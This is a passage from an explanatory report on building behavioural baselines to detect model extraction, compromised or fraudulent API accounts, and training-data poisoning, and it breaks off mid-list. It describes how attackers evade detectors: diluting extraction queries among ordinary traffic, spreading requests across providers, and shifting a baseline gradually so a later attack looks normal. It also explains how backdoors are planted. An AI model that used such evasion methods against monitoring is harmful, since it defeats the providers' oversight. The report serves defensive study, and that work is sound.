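# Behavioural baselines for detecting model extraction, compromised accounts and training-data poisoning

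## What is a behavioural baseline, and what is it meant to catch?

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how a user, a group of users or a machine-learning model normally behaves. Providers of AI models record ordinary use, compare new activity with that record, and flag anything that differs from it by more than a set threshold. This procedure is called anomaly detection, and banks have long used it against card fraud. AI providers use it mainly to catch three kinds of harm: copying a model by collecting its answers, using a customer's account without the customer's consent, and planting harmful examples in a model's training data.

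Business customers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive replies. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. The provider can therefore count and time each account's requests and examine their contents. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* lists three things for a provider to track: the pattern of requests, the distribution of inputs and the speed of use.

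### Attacks that appear only in aggregate

Some attacks cannot be recognised from any single request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that resembles prompts it found in its own traffic. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". An ordinary business might send the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

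A filter that checks one request at a time would miss this pattern, because the evidence is in how many requests there are, how similar they are and how heavily they focus on a single skill. The provider therefore has to judge a whole traffic window, meaning a batch of consecutive queries from one account or many. Similarity is harder to measure than volume, because two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. Providers can handle this by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Near-copies then form a tight cluster even when their wording varies.

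However, repetition does not prove an attack. A retailer that uses a model to summarise every product review will also send tens of thousands of prompts from one template. The provider needs to know how much repetition is usual among its customers, and for what kinds of work, before it can call any amount unusual.

### Anomaly detection and signature matching

The older and simpler way to catch an attacker is to look for signatures, which are recorded marks of known attacks, such as a fragment of malicious code, the network address of a known offender or the exact text of an abusive prompt. Signature matching rarely flags innocent activity if the signature is specific enough, and an analyst can see at once why an alert arose. But it only catches attacks that someone has seen before, so an attacker who rewords the data-analyst prompt escapes a signature that consists of its exact text.

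Anomaly detection starts from the other end, with a description of normal behaviour and no description of the attack at all. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at SRI International, gave this idea its standard form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her hypothesis was that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system must use the system abnormally, so that a record of use should reveal the intrusion even when nobody knows what the weakness is. Her model works in four steps:

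1. The system writes an audit record of each action: who acted, on what, when, and with what use of resources.
2. From these records it builds a profile of each user's normal activity, for example the number of files that the user opens in a day.
3. It compares new activity with the profile and writes an anomaly record when the difference is too large.
4. Rules determine what follows, such as an update to the profile or a report to a security officer.

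Denning offered several statistical tests for the third step. One of the simplest takes the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* (a measure of the usual spread around the mean) of past observations, and flags a new observation *x* when it lies more than *d* standard deviations away:

|*x* − *m*| > *d* × *s*

Suppose an account sends an average of 300 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 50. If *d* is 4, the test flags any day with fewer than 100 requests or more than 500. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of days, here 6.25%, fall this far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the figure is far smaller, about 6 days in 100,000. Both figures assume that the account's habits don't change.

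Her examples apply to AI services with little change. A person who logs in with a stolen password may appear at a different hour or from a different place than the owner, and may browse directories instead of editing programs as the owner would. A user who tries to piece together restricted information from a database through many permitted queries may retrieve more records than usual. The second case closely resembles copying a model through its answers.

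The hypothesis can fail in two ways. Unusual behaviour is often innocent, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that a baseline may not capture how varied legitimate use is. An attack can also look normal, because a capable adversary can make malicious traffic resemble the rest. Denning's reasoning is strongest when the attacker's goal requires abnormal use. For example, someone who needs millions of answers on one subject still has to request them, even if they can hide the pattern.

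Providers use both methods. Once they detect a campaign from an unusual pattern, they use its network addresses and other technical traces as signatures. Anthropic shares these with other AI developers and cloud companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI also shares such indicators, and that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised copying.

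### Model extraction

Model extraction means reproducing a model, or some of its abilities, by querying it and training another model on the answers. The attacker doesn't need to break into the provider's computers. According to RAND's *Model Extraction*, the attacker gets a copy at a fraction of the original cost and can sell it, build it into an imitation product, or use it as a private "training range" to search for weaknesses before attacking the original. RAND rates the attack as relatively easy where the provider sets no access controls or query limits.

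The underlying technique, distillation, trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is often legitimate, and developers regularly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence. An authorised developer may also have access to the teacher's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Adversarial distillation is done without the provider's permission, often in breach of the terms of use, and the adversary usually has only the teacher's outputs to work with.

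Providers object to model extraction partly for commercial reasons, because the copyist acquires abilities that the provider spent a great deal to develop. They also object on safety grounds. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a student model can learn the teacher's abilities without inheriting the safeguards on their use, so a copy of a model with strong hacking skills might assist with attacks that the original would refuse. OpenAI has an obvious business interest in this argument, but that interest doesn't affect whether a copy can lack the original's safeguards.

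A provider cannot tell from a query alone whether it is permitted. The Frontier Model Forum lists several methods of adversarial distillation and notes that each also has benign uses. For example, a malicious actor may ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain each grade, then train on the explanations. Researchers evaluating their own model make the same request. A baseline can show that an account is collecting graded answers on an unusual scale, but whether the account is allowed to do so depends on contracts and identities, which the provider has to check by other means.

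### Compromised and fraudulent accounts

A compromised account is a genuine customer's account or key that an intruder controls. The intruder may want to use an expensive model at the owner's expense, read the owner's stored data, or work under a name the provider already trusts. Often the intruder has no interest in the model itself. The requests may be ordinary in every respect except who sends them.

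A fraudulent account, by contrast, is opened under false pretences and never had a legitimate owner. Anthropic attributes about 24,000 of these to the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. The two types need different tests, because only a compromised account has a history of legitimate use to compare with the intruder's behaviour. A provider can instead compare a fraudulent account with other accounts of the same age. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US security advisory, recommends watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, which most new customers presumably do not.

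### Data poisoning

Data poisoning targets a model's training rather than its use. The attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, for instance by putting them on web pages that a developer is likely to collect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from attacks that change its behaviour on only a few.

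In general degradation, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model useless. In an early case, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to reject genuine mail. Such damage usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues add that a developer would rather stop the attack during training, because by the time these measures fall, the model is already damaged.

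A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Such a model can perform as well as before on images without the trigger, so its average score on ordinary test images may hardly change. A baseline of general performance is therefore reasonably good at detecting degradation but poor at detecting backdoors.

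Poisoning can also corrupt a baseline. Every baseline depends on a reference set of past behaviour, which the provider compares with new behaviour and assumes is clean. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because a plant's readings change gradually as it runs. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period trains the detector to accept them, so the real attack later passes as normal.

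### Three attacks, three comparisons

No single baseline covers all of this, because each attack departs from a different kind of normality.

| Attack | What the provider measures | What it compares the measurement with |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Volume, similarity and subject matter of queries, from one account or from several together | The population of users |
| Compromised account | Times, places, volume and subject matter of one account's requests | The same account's past |
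| Data poisoning | The model's scores on a fixed set of tests | The same model's past scores |

A user's activity can be compared with their own past or with other users' activity, and each comparison can miss abuse that the other catches. Suppose a small firm sends 50 requests a day until a thief obtains its key and raises the number to 2,000. That is a fortyfold jump from the firm's own past, but a comparison with all users would miss it because large customers send 100,000 a day. Now suppose someone opens an account solely for extraction and sends 2,000 near-identical reasoning problems every day from the start. The account's own history is steady, so only a comparison with other users would show that it is unusual. If a poisoned model starts to give worse answers, every customer may go on behaving exactly as before, and then neither comparison would detect the problem.

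The categories can overlap. An extraction campaign run through stolen keys departs from both the past behaviour of those accounts and the usual pattern across the population. An extractor can also weaken the population comparison by spreading requests thinly. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies they accuse distribute requests over several providers and platforms, so each provider sees only part of the pattern.

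Comparisons with the past are complicated by drift, which is a change over time in how users or a model behave, whatever the cause. The small firm might reach 2,000 requests a day because it launched a successful product. A model's scores might fall because its developer changed the training recipe. The baseline shows the change in either case, but not its cause.

### How to score a detector

Four quantities describe how well a detector performs. Suppose that a provider examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and that the detector produces these results:

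| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks: 90 out of 135, or about 67%.
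- The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks before anyone applies a detector: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

If a provider lowers the threshold so that smaller departures count as anomalies, the true and false positive rates generally both rise. The detector catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers. The rates are hard to interpret unless the provider says what counts as one case. If the detector judges every account once a day, a false positive rate of 1% means an honest customer can expect three or four false alarms a year.

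Precision matters most to the people who investigate the alerts, and it depends on the base rate as well as the detector. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to attackers, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 50 legitimate users, and precision would drop to roughly 15%.

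## How is a baseline of normal use built?

To build a baseline, a provider has to decide whose behaviour to measure, what to record about it, what to compare it with, how large a difference should raise an alert, and how often to update the baseline. Each decision affects the share of attacks the detector catches and the number of honest customers it flags.

### Choosing the unit

The smallest practical unit for a baseline is the API key. A customer may use one key for a public chatbot and another for processing documents overnight, and traffic on each key will probably be steadier than the two combined. Larger units, such as the account or the whole organisation, can reveal activity that someone has divided among several keys, but they can also hide a small theft. If a thief sends 500 requests a day through a key that normally carries 100, the key's traffic rises to six times its normal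 level, but the total for an organisation that normally sends 100,000 requests a day rises by only 0.5%.

A provider can also judge the queries in a traffic window together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses batches of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service.

Services that don't require an account have no obvious unit for a baseline. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public a free chatbot and published about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them. Visitors did not sign up, so the researchers pieced conversations together from network addresses and from request headers, which contain the visitor's browser version and preferred languages. They found that some people's addresses changed mid-conversation, while the headers rarely did.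 A provider that treats each address as one person will therefore count some people twice, and will also merge people who share an office connection.

### Choosing the features

A feature is any aspect of behaviour that the provider can measure. Length features usually count tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Feature | What the provider might record | An innocent reason for a change |
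|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests and tokens per day | The customer launches a product |
| Timing | Active hours, gaps between requests | The customer moves work to the night |
| Length | Tokens in each request and answer | The customer starts to summarise long documents |
| Choice of model | Share of requests to each model | The provider releases a new model |
| Tool use | How often the model runs code or searches the web | The customer adopts a coding assistant |
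| Topics | Clusters of prompt embeddings | The customer enters a new market |
| Client software | Name and version of the program that sends requests | The program updates itself |
| Network | Addresses and countries | Staff travel |
| Payment | Card, billing country, failed charges | A card expires |

Checking more features can catch more attackers, but it can also flag more legitimate customers by mistake. If a provider tests nine features separately, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and the features vary independently, nearly 9% of legitimate accounts will fail at least one test. The provider can avoid this by combining the features into one score or by setting a stricter threshold for each.

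The length and timing of an account's requests and answers show a good deal about the kind of work it does. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents a year of requests to a commercial platform that hosts thousands of models. The published record contains times, token counts, models and anonymised user identifiers, but no prompts. Requests to MiniMax-M2.5, which customers use heavily for coding, have long inputs, short answers and short gaps between them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, produces longer answers, and its users wait longer before sending the next request. An account that switches from one profile to the other has probably changed its work, although these measurements cannot show what the new work is about.

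### What the provider can see

Times, token counts and network addresses are metadata, information about a request other than its content. To measure topics or find near-copies of a prompt, the provider has to process the text itself, which is more intrusive and more expensive. The Alan Turing Institute warns that privacy concerns may limit what a provider can collect, that the logs of a busy service may reach petabytes, and that live analysis can add 5 to 20 milliseconds to each request. Nixon and colleagues' platform received about 36 trillion input tokens in a year, or more than 140 terabytes of text at roughly four characters per token.

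Providers can reduce the intrusion by studying text only in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio is a system for learning how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether private information can leak from it, describes the main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of what each user asked for and leaves out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar descriptions and summarises each group.
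3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. Another language model grades each summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still get through if several of these safeguards fail together. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member of it.

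Such a system can supply a baseline of what the whole population asks about, and a campaign across hundreds of accounts could stand out as a large new group. It is much less useful against a lone intruder. If the intruder holds 30 unusual conversations through a stolen account, the third step may discard them to protect the privacy of ordinary users.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not retain their prompts and answers. The provider can still count and time their requests. If the contract allows, it can also calculate a feature such as an embedding while it handles the request, and keep only the result. But it can't reread the text when an alert comes, or measure old traffic again with a better method.

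When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the account, payment and network records, while the model's developer sees little more than the requests. If the cloud company also runs the model on its own computers, the developer may not see the requests either. Neither company could then build a baseline from all the features in the table unless they shared data.

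### How skewed and changeable real traffic is

Averages describe language-model traffic poorly. In WildChat, the mean prompt was 296 tokens long, with a standard deviation of 1,609. Applied to these figures with *d* set to 4, Denning's test would flag only prompts longer than about 6,700 tokens. The lower limit would fall below zero, so no prompt could count as too short. Most conversations were brief, but 3.7% ran to more than ten exchanges. Zhao and colleagues also identified 68 languages. WildChat's users were people who wanted a free chatbot, so these figures would make a poor baseline for paying businesses.

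Commercial traffic is skewed too. Nixon and colleagues recorded 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 19,400 each. But most users sent relatively few requests to a handful of models, while a small number sent many requests to a wide range of models. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these heavy users may be automated applications, proxy services or programs that route requests among models.

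A provider can make usage data easier to compare by taking logarithms, so that a rise from 100 to 200 requests counts the same as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. It can also use percentiles, which depend on an account's rank among others and not on how large the largest accounts are.

Traffic on this platform also changed a lot within the year. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. The number of models in use each day rose from under 100 to a peak of more than 400, and the models that were most popular in the first months lost much of their share to newer ones. If the platform had fixed its baseline in April 2025, a typical answer a year later would have looked unusually short.

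A provider also can't be sure that its past traffic was legitimate. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops over time, examined a later and larger release of WildChat and found huge spikes in daily conversations. A filter removed 3,099 addresses with 677,000 conversations between them, an average of more than 200 each. The remaining 1.8 million addresses averaged about 1.4 each. A provider that used the unfiltered data as its reference set would have counted those spikes as normal use.

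Nixon and colleagues found a similar case, in which many users of one popular model became active at about the same time. They suggest these may have been related accounts that split their traffic to stay under the platform's limits. The record does not show whether they are right, so it is unclear whether this traffic belongs in a reference set.

### Choosing the comparison

An account's own history is of little use as a baseline when it is short, and WildChat averaged only about five conversations per address. A baseline drawn from the whole population is always available, but comparing an account with it can miss even a large jump in that account's use, as with the small firm whose key was stolen.

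A peer group lies between the two and consists of customers who resemble the account in ways such as size, industry, payment plan or software. A law firm that sends 3,000 requests a day may be typical among all customers but still send ten times as many as any other law firm on the same plan.

Peer groups can also mislead. If the provider groups accounts by the industry customers declare, an attacker can declare one in which heavy use is common. If it groups them by behaviour, several hundred accounts in the same extraction campaign may form their own group, in which each account looks normal. The provider therefore has to compare groups with one another as well as accounts within each group.

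New accounts have no past at all, so the provider has to begin with their peers and give more weight to each account's own behaviour as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version is:

expected volume = *w* × (the account's own median) + (1 − *w*) × (the peer median), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of days of history, and *k* is the number of days after which the account's own record counts as much as its peers'. Suppose *k* is 15, the peer median is 200 requests a day, and a new account sends 5,000 a day from the start. After 5 days *w* is 0.25 and the expected volume is 1,400, so 5,000 still looks far too high. After 60 days *w* is 0.8 and the expected volume is 4,040, so the account's own history has made 5,000 look nearly normal. This is a reason to keep a separate peer comparison even for older accounts.

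A new account is probably best compared with others that joined recently. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, users who joined later typically sent longer inputs than earlier users, and they differed more from one another. A provider that compared them with its first customers would flag many of them only because they joined later.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose an account sent 40, 44, 38, 52, 41, 47 and 43 requests on seven days. In order of size these are 38, 40, 41, 43, 44, 47 and 52, so the median, or middle value, is 43. The distances from the median, again in order, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Their median is 3, and this figure is the median absolute deviation (MAD). It measures the usual spread, as the standard deviation does. If data follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives approximately the standard deviation, so the provider can score a new observation *x* as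 follows:

score = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

A day of 90 requests scores (90 − 43) / (1.4826 × 3), or about 10.6. The mean and standard deviation of the same seven days would give 9.8, so on clean data the choice hardly matters. It matters much more if the record already contains an attack. Suppose a thief tested the key on an eighth day, also with 90 requests, and nobody noticed. When the thief returns and sends 90 again, the scores are quite different:

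| Days in the record | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ordinary days | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| The same seven days and one day of 90 | 2.4 | 9.0 |

With a threshold of 4, the test that uses the mean would now miss the attack. One extreme value pulls the mean towards it and inflates the standard deviation even more, because that calculation squares each value's distance from the mean. The median depends mainly on the order of the values, so it would barely move even if the thief had sent 9,000 requests on the eighth day. An attacker who controls a single value can shift the mean as far as they like, but they would need to control about half of the values in the record to do the same to the median and the MAD.

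The MAD can fail for very regular accounts. If a scheduled program sends exactly 500 requests on most days, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A provider can prevent this by setting a minimum spread, such as 5% of the median.

The provider still has to decide which score should raise an alert. Skewed traffic produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve predicts, so it is safer to take the threshold from the data, as Liu and colleagues do. They compare batches of legitimate queries with one another 1,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences, so about one in twenty of these comparisons exceeds it. They keep a fifth of the legitimate queries out of this procedure and use them to estimate the false positive rate, because a threshold can look better than it is on the data used to set it.

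### Seasonal patterns and automated agents

Normal use varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Traffic on Nixon and colleagues' platform was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. If an office sends 1,000 requests each weekday and 50 each weekend day, its daily median is 1,000. Compared with that median, every Saturday looks like a sharp drop in use, but a Sunday when a thief adds 900 requests, for a total of 950, looks ordinary.

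The provider can avoid this error by comparing Sundays with earlier Sundays, or each hour with the same hour in previous weeks, but finer comparisons need longer records. A week has 168 hours, so after eight weeks the provider has over 1,300 hourly counts for an account but only eight for any particular hour of the week. Annual events such as holidays are even harder to account for, because a new service has data on at most one occurrence of each.

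Successive hours also resemble each other. Nixon and colleagues found that requests to most models came in bursts and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. Ten alerts in ten consecutive hours may therefore have a single cause, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Automated agents make normal behaviour harder to define. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes traffic in which a long context accumulates and tools trigger frequent requests, with human-paced pauses in between. One instruction from a programmer may set off dozens of requests within minutes.

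Requests that arrive faster than anyone could type are ordinary on Nixon and colleagues' platform, although they were once a reasonable sign of automation and, on a service for human users, could suggest abuse. About half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and about 80% within ten seconds. Typical users still left minutes between requests, though the gap shortened towards early 2026, which Nixon and colleagues attribute partly to agents. Both findings can hold if a small number of automated users send most of the requests.

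When an honest customer adopts an agent, their volume, timing, request length, tool use and client software may all change on the same day, but the same changes could also occur when a thief takes over the account. Comparing the customer with a peer group helps distinguish the two cases. If a thousand customers change in the same way in the week that a new coding tool comes out, the tool is the most likely explanation. The provider can also compare agents only with other agents. But it shouldn't trust an account just because the client software has a familiar name, since attackers can use popular tools too, or copy the names that those tools send.

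### Updating the baseline

If a provider updates a baseline too slowly, it flags customers for ordinary growth. Sometimes the provider causes the change in use. The WildChat researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, and a baseline for choice of model would have shown all of its users stopping their use of GPT-4 at once. Providers can prevent such alarms by logging their own changes and restarting the baselines that each change affects.

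Updating the baseline too readily lets an attacker move it. Suppose the provider recalculates the baseline from the latest week for the account with a median of 43 requests a day. An attacker who raises the volume by 5% a week will reach 90 requests a day after about 15 weeks, although no single week differs much from the one before. The median gives little protection against this because it resists a few extreme values among many normal ones, but here all the recent values rise together.

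In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured how well this kind of attack works against a detector that monitors an internet backbone, the main links that carry traffic between cities. The detector learns how traffic on the links normally varies together and flags traffic that does not fit. Its operators retrain it every week because the traffic changes over time. An attacker who wants to send a flood of traffic across the network later without setting off an alarm first sends harmless extra traffic along the same route, so that large swings there come to look normal.

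The researchers tested a quick version of the attack on 2004 data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector originally missed 3.67% of floods. After one week of extra traffic that raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. This attacker could see only the traffic on the link where they entered the network.

In the gradual version, the attacker increased the load by a fixed percentage each week. The researchers retrained the detector weekly and left out any traffic it had flagged. When the load grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and when it grew by 15%, the detector missed more than 70%. At the slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic the attacker sent to prepare for the floods.

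The gradual test used simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed so much between weeks that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. The simulation had no such drift, and Rubinstein and colleagues regard it as an easy case for the detector. The percentages may not apply to AI services, where the traffic and detectors are different, but any provider that retrains on recent traffic could be attacked the same way. Liu and colleagues also examine contamination of the reference set in their work on traffic windows.

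ANTIDOTE, the defence the researchers proposed, replaces the detector's usual measure of spread with the median absolute deviation and sets a threshold that allows for more extreme values than a bell curve does. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that the two detectors performed similarly on clean data. When an attacker raised the load by 10% within a single training week, the original detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse.

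A provider can also keep a sample of old traffic that it trusts and test each updated baseline against it. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied gradual poisoning of detectors for industrial control systems. In its tests on synthetic signals, an attacker could not get the detector to accept the larger attacks without setting off an alarm, either during the poisoning or when the detector examined a clean sample. For the account that climbs from 43 requests to 90, a provider can similarly compare the latest week with a week from four months ago as well as with the week before. Control charts can also help detect gradual change by adding up small changes in the same direction.

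An honest business that doubles its use over four months will also fail these checks, so the provider may have to ask the customer whether the extra use is its own.

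## How can a stream of queries show that a model is being copied?

Someone copying a model has to send it a great many queries and chooses them to get answers useful for training the copy, whereas ordinary customers ask because they want the answers themselves. Detectors of model extraction look for this difference in the queries as a group, since each query may look innocent by itself. The first detectors protected image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. These detectors did well on pictures but poorly when researchers later tried them on text.

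### Distances between pictures

In early attacks on image classifiers, the attacker had only a few genuine pictures and used the model's answers to them to train a rough copy. The attacker then used the copy to make slightly altered versions of each picture and sent these to the model for more answers.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, introduced a detector that takes advantage of this procedure. An altered picture lies at a set distance from the picture it came from, where distance means the overall difference between their pixels. The distances in an attacker's stream therefore pile up at a few values. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of ordinary customers' pictures. PRADA tests each customer's stream in four steps:

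1. It measures the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier one that the model put in the same class. To save time, it searches only a subset of the earlier pictures.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest. The test gives a number *W* between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances fit a bell curve badly.
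4. It raises an alarm if *W* is below a threshold that the provider chose.

Juuti and colleagues tried this on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They simulated 30 legitimate customers, who each sent 6,000 pictures. At a threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms for the digit classifier's customers. PRADA caught two attacks that used altered copies of genuine digits, one after 120 queries and the other after 130. Both attackers sent their first altered picture only after query 100. PRADA caught a third attack, which began with thousands of random images, after 5,560 queries.

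Attacks were harder to detect with traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack completely, because the attack's altered pictures happened to be about as far apart as genuine signs are. A threshold of 0.94 caught this attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms in a test that imitated a self-driving car. Such a car produces nearly identical pictures because it photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

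SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts how many pairs of an account's queries are nearly the same and flags the account if there are too many. To compare queries, it uses an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. According to a review by Liu and colleagues, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate accounts across 13 sets of image queries. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to copy the model.

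Both methods work best when the attacker makes new queries out of old ones. An attacker can also send genuine pictures unrelated to the classifier's purpose, such as photographs of clothes to a model that reads digits. The model still has to answer, and its answers carry information about it. These pictures are neither near-copies nor a set distance apart. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a later defence, tested PRADA against an attack of this type called KnockoffNets and found that PRADA was insensitive to it.

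### Comparison with the model's training data

A detector can easily recognise pictures of clothes as odd if it has a model of what a digit classifier normally receives. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a detector called VarDetect. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers (here, 32) from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. The researchers needed no examples of real attacks to train this network. They used the classifier's own training pictures and noisy versions of them, and trained the network to place the two groups in separate regions of the compressed space.

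VarDetect then keeps each customer's latest 100 pictures and uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far their distribution in this space is from that of the training pictures. Liu and colleagues use the same measure for text.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Attackers sent random pixels, altered versions of genuine pictures, or unrelated photographs. Legitimate customers sent either the usual kinds of picture or related kinds that the classifier had not learned, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect caught every type of attack on all three classifiers and flagged no legitimate customers. At 0.25 it flagged the customers who sent unfamiliar kinds of picture on two of the classifiers, and at 1.0 it missed the attackers who sent unrelated photographs on two.

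Detection did not always prevent a useful copy. In another test, VarDetect blocked attackers as soon as they crossed the threshold. When an attacker tried to copy the clothing classifier using 100,000 unrelated photographs, blocking cut the copy's accuracy from 81% to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. But when an attacker used altered versions of genuine pictures, accuracy fell only from 85% to 75.5%, probably because the copy had already learned a good deal from the genuine pictures before the alarm.

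VarDetect also had trouble detecting attackers who mixed innocent queries with their own. On the clothing classifier, it caught streams in which 15% of queries belonged to the attack but missed those with 5%. Attack queries can be diluted in the same way without any attempt to hide them, if several people share an account and only one of them is copying the model.

*FDINet* (2023) similarly compares features of incoming queries with those of the model's training set. It needs only about 50 queries to raise an alarm, and also looks for accounts whose queries deviate in the same way.

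Customers send a traffic-sign classifier images of traffic signs, so its training data is a good guide to normal use. But a general language model is trained on so many subjects that its training data gives little indication of what customers usually ask. For text, a provider therefore needs a different reference set, and the natural candidate is its own record of past customer queries.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

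Liu and colleagues compare each traffic window with past queries that the provider believes to be legitimate. They turn every query into an embedding, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much the distributions of the two sets of embeddings differ.

The calculation starts with the similarity of two embeddings *x* and *y*:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

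Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the embeddings. The similarity is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *σ* determines how quickly the similarity falls. Liu and colleagues base *σ* on the typical distance between legitimate queries, and average the results over four bandwidths so that they don't depend too much on any one.

For *m* incoming queries *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ and *n* reference queries *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the squared discrepancy is

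MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where

- *A* = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / *m*(*m* − 1), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*, is the average similarity of two different incoming queries;
- *B* = Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *n*(*n* − 1), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*, is the average similarity of two different reference queries;
- *C* = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / *mn*, summed over all *i* and *j*, is the average similarity of an incoming query and a reference query.

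If both groups come from the same distribution, an incoming query resembles a reference query about as much as it resembles another incoming one. All three averages are then about equal, and MMD² is close to zero. If the incoming queries are much more alike than usual, or concern unusual subjects, then *A* + *B* exceeds 2*C*. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Incoming window | *A* | *B* | *C* | MMD² |
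|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Attack traffic only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5% attack traffic, 95% ordinary | 0.2915 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.0015 |

The last row shows why an attack is hard to detect in mixed traffic. The attack makes up a twentieth of the window, but MMD² is only a four-hundredth of its value for a pure attack. In general, if attack queries make up a share *ρ* of the window and the reference set is clean, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for a pure attack. An attacker who halves their share of the traffic therefore cuts the expected MMD² to a quarter.

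Even two batches of legitimate queries differ slightly by chance, so Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these differences. They compare each new window of queries with 20 reference batches and flag it if the average difference is above the threshold.

### Results on text

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, each with one set from an attacker and one from normal use. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods:

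- One method generates medical questions, which the researchers paired with medical questions from the WildChat conversations.
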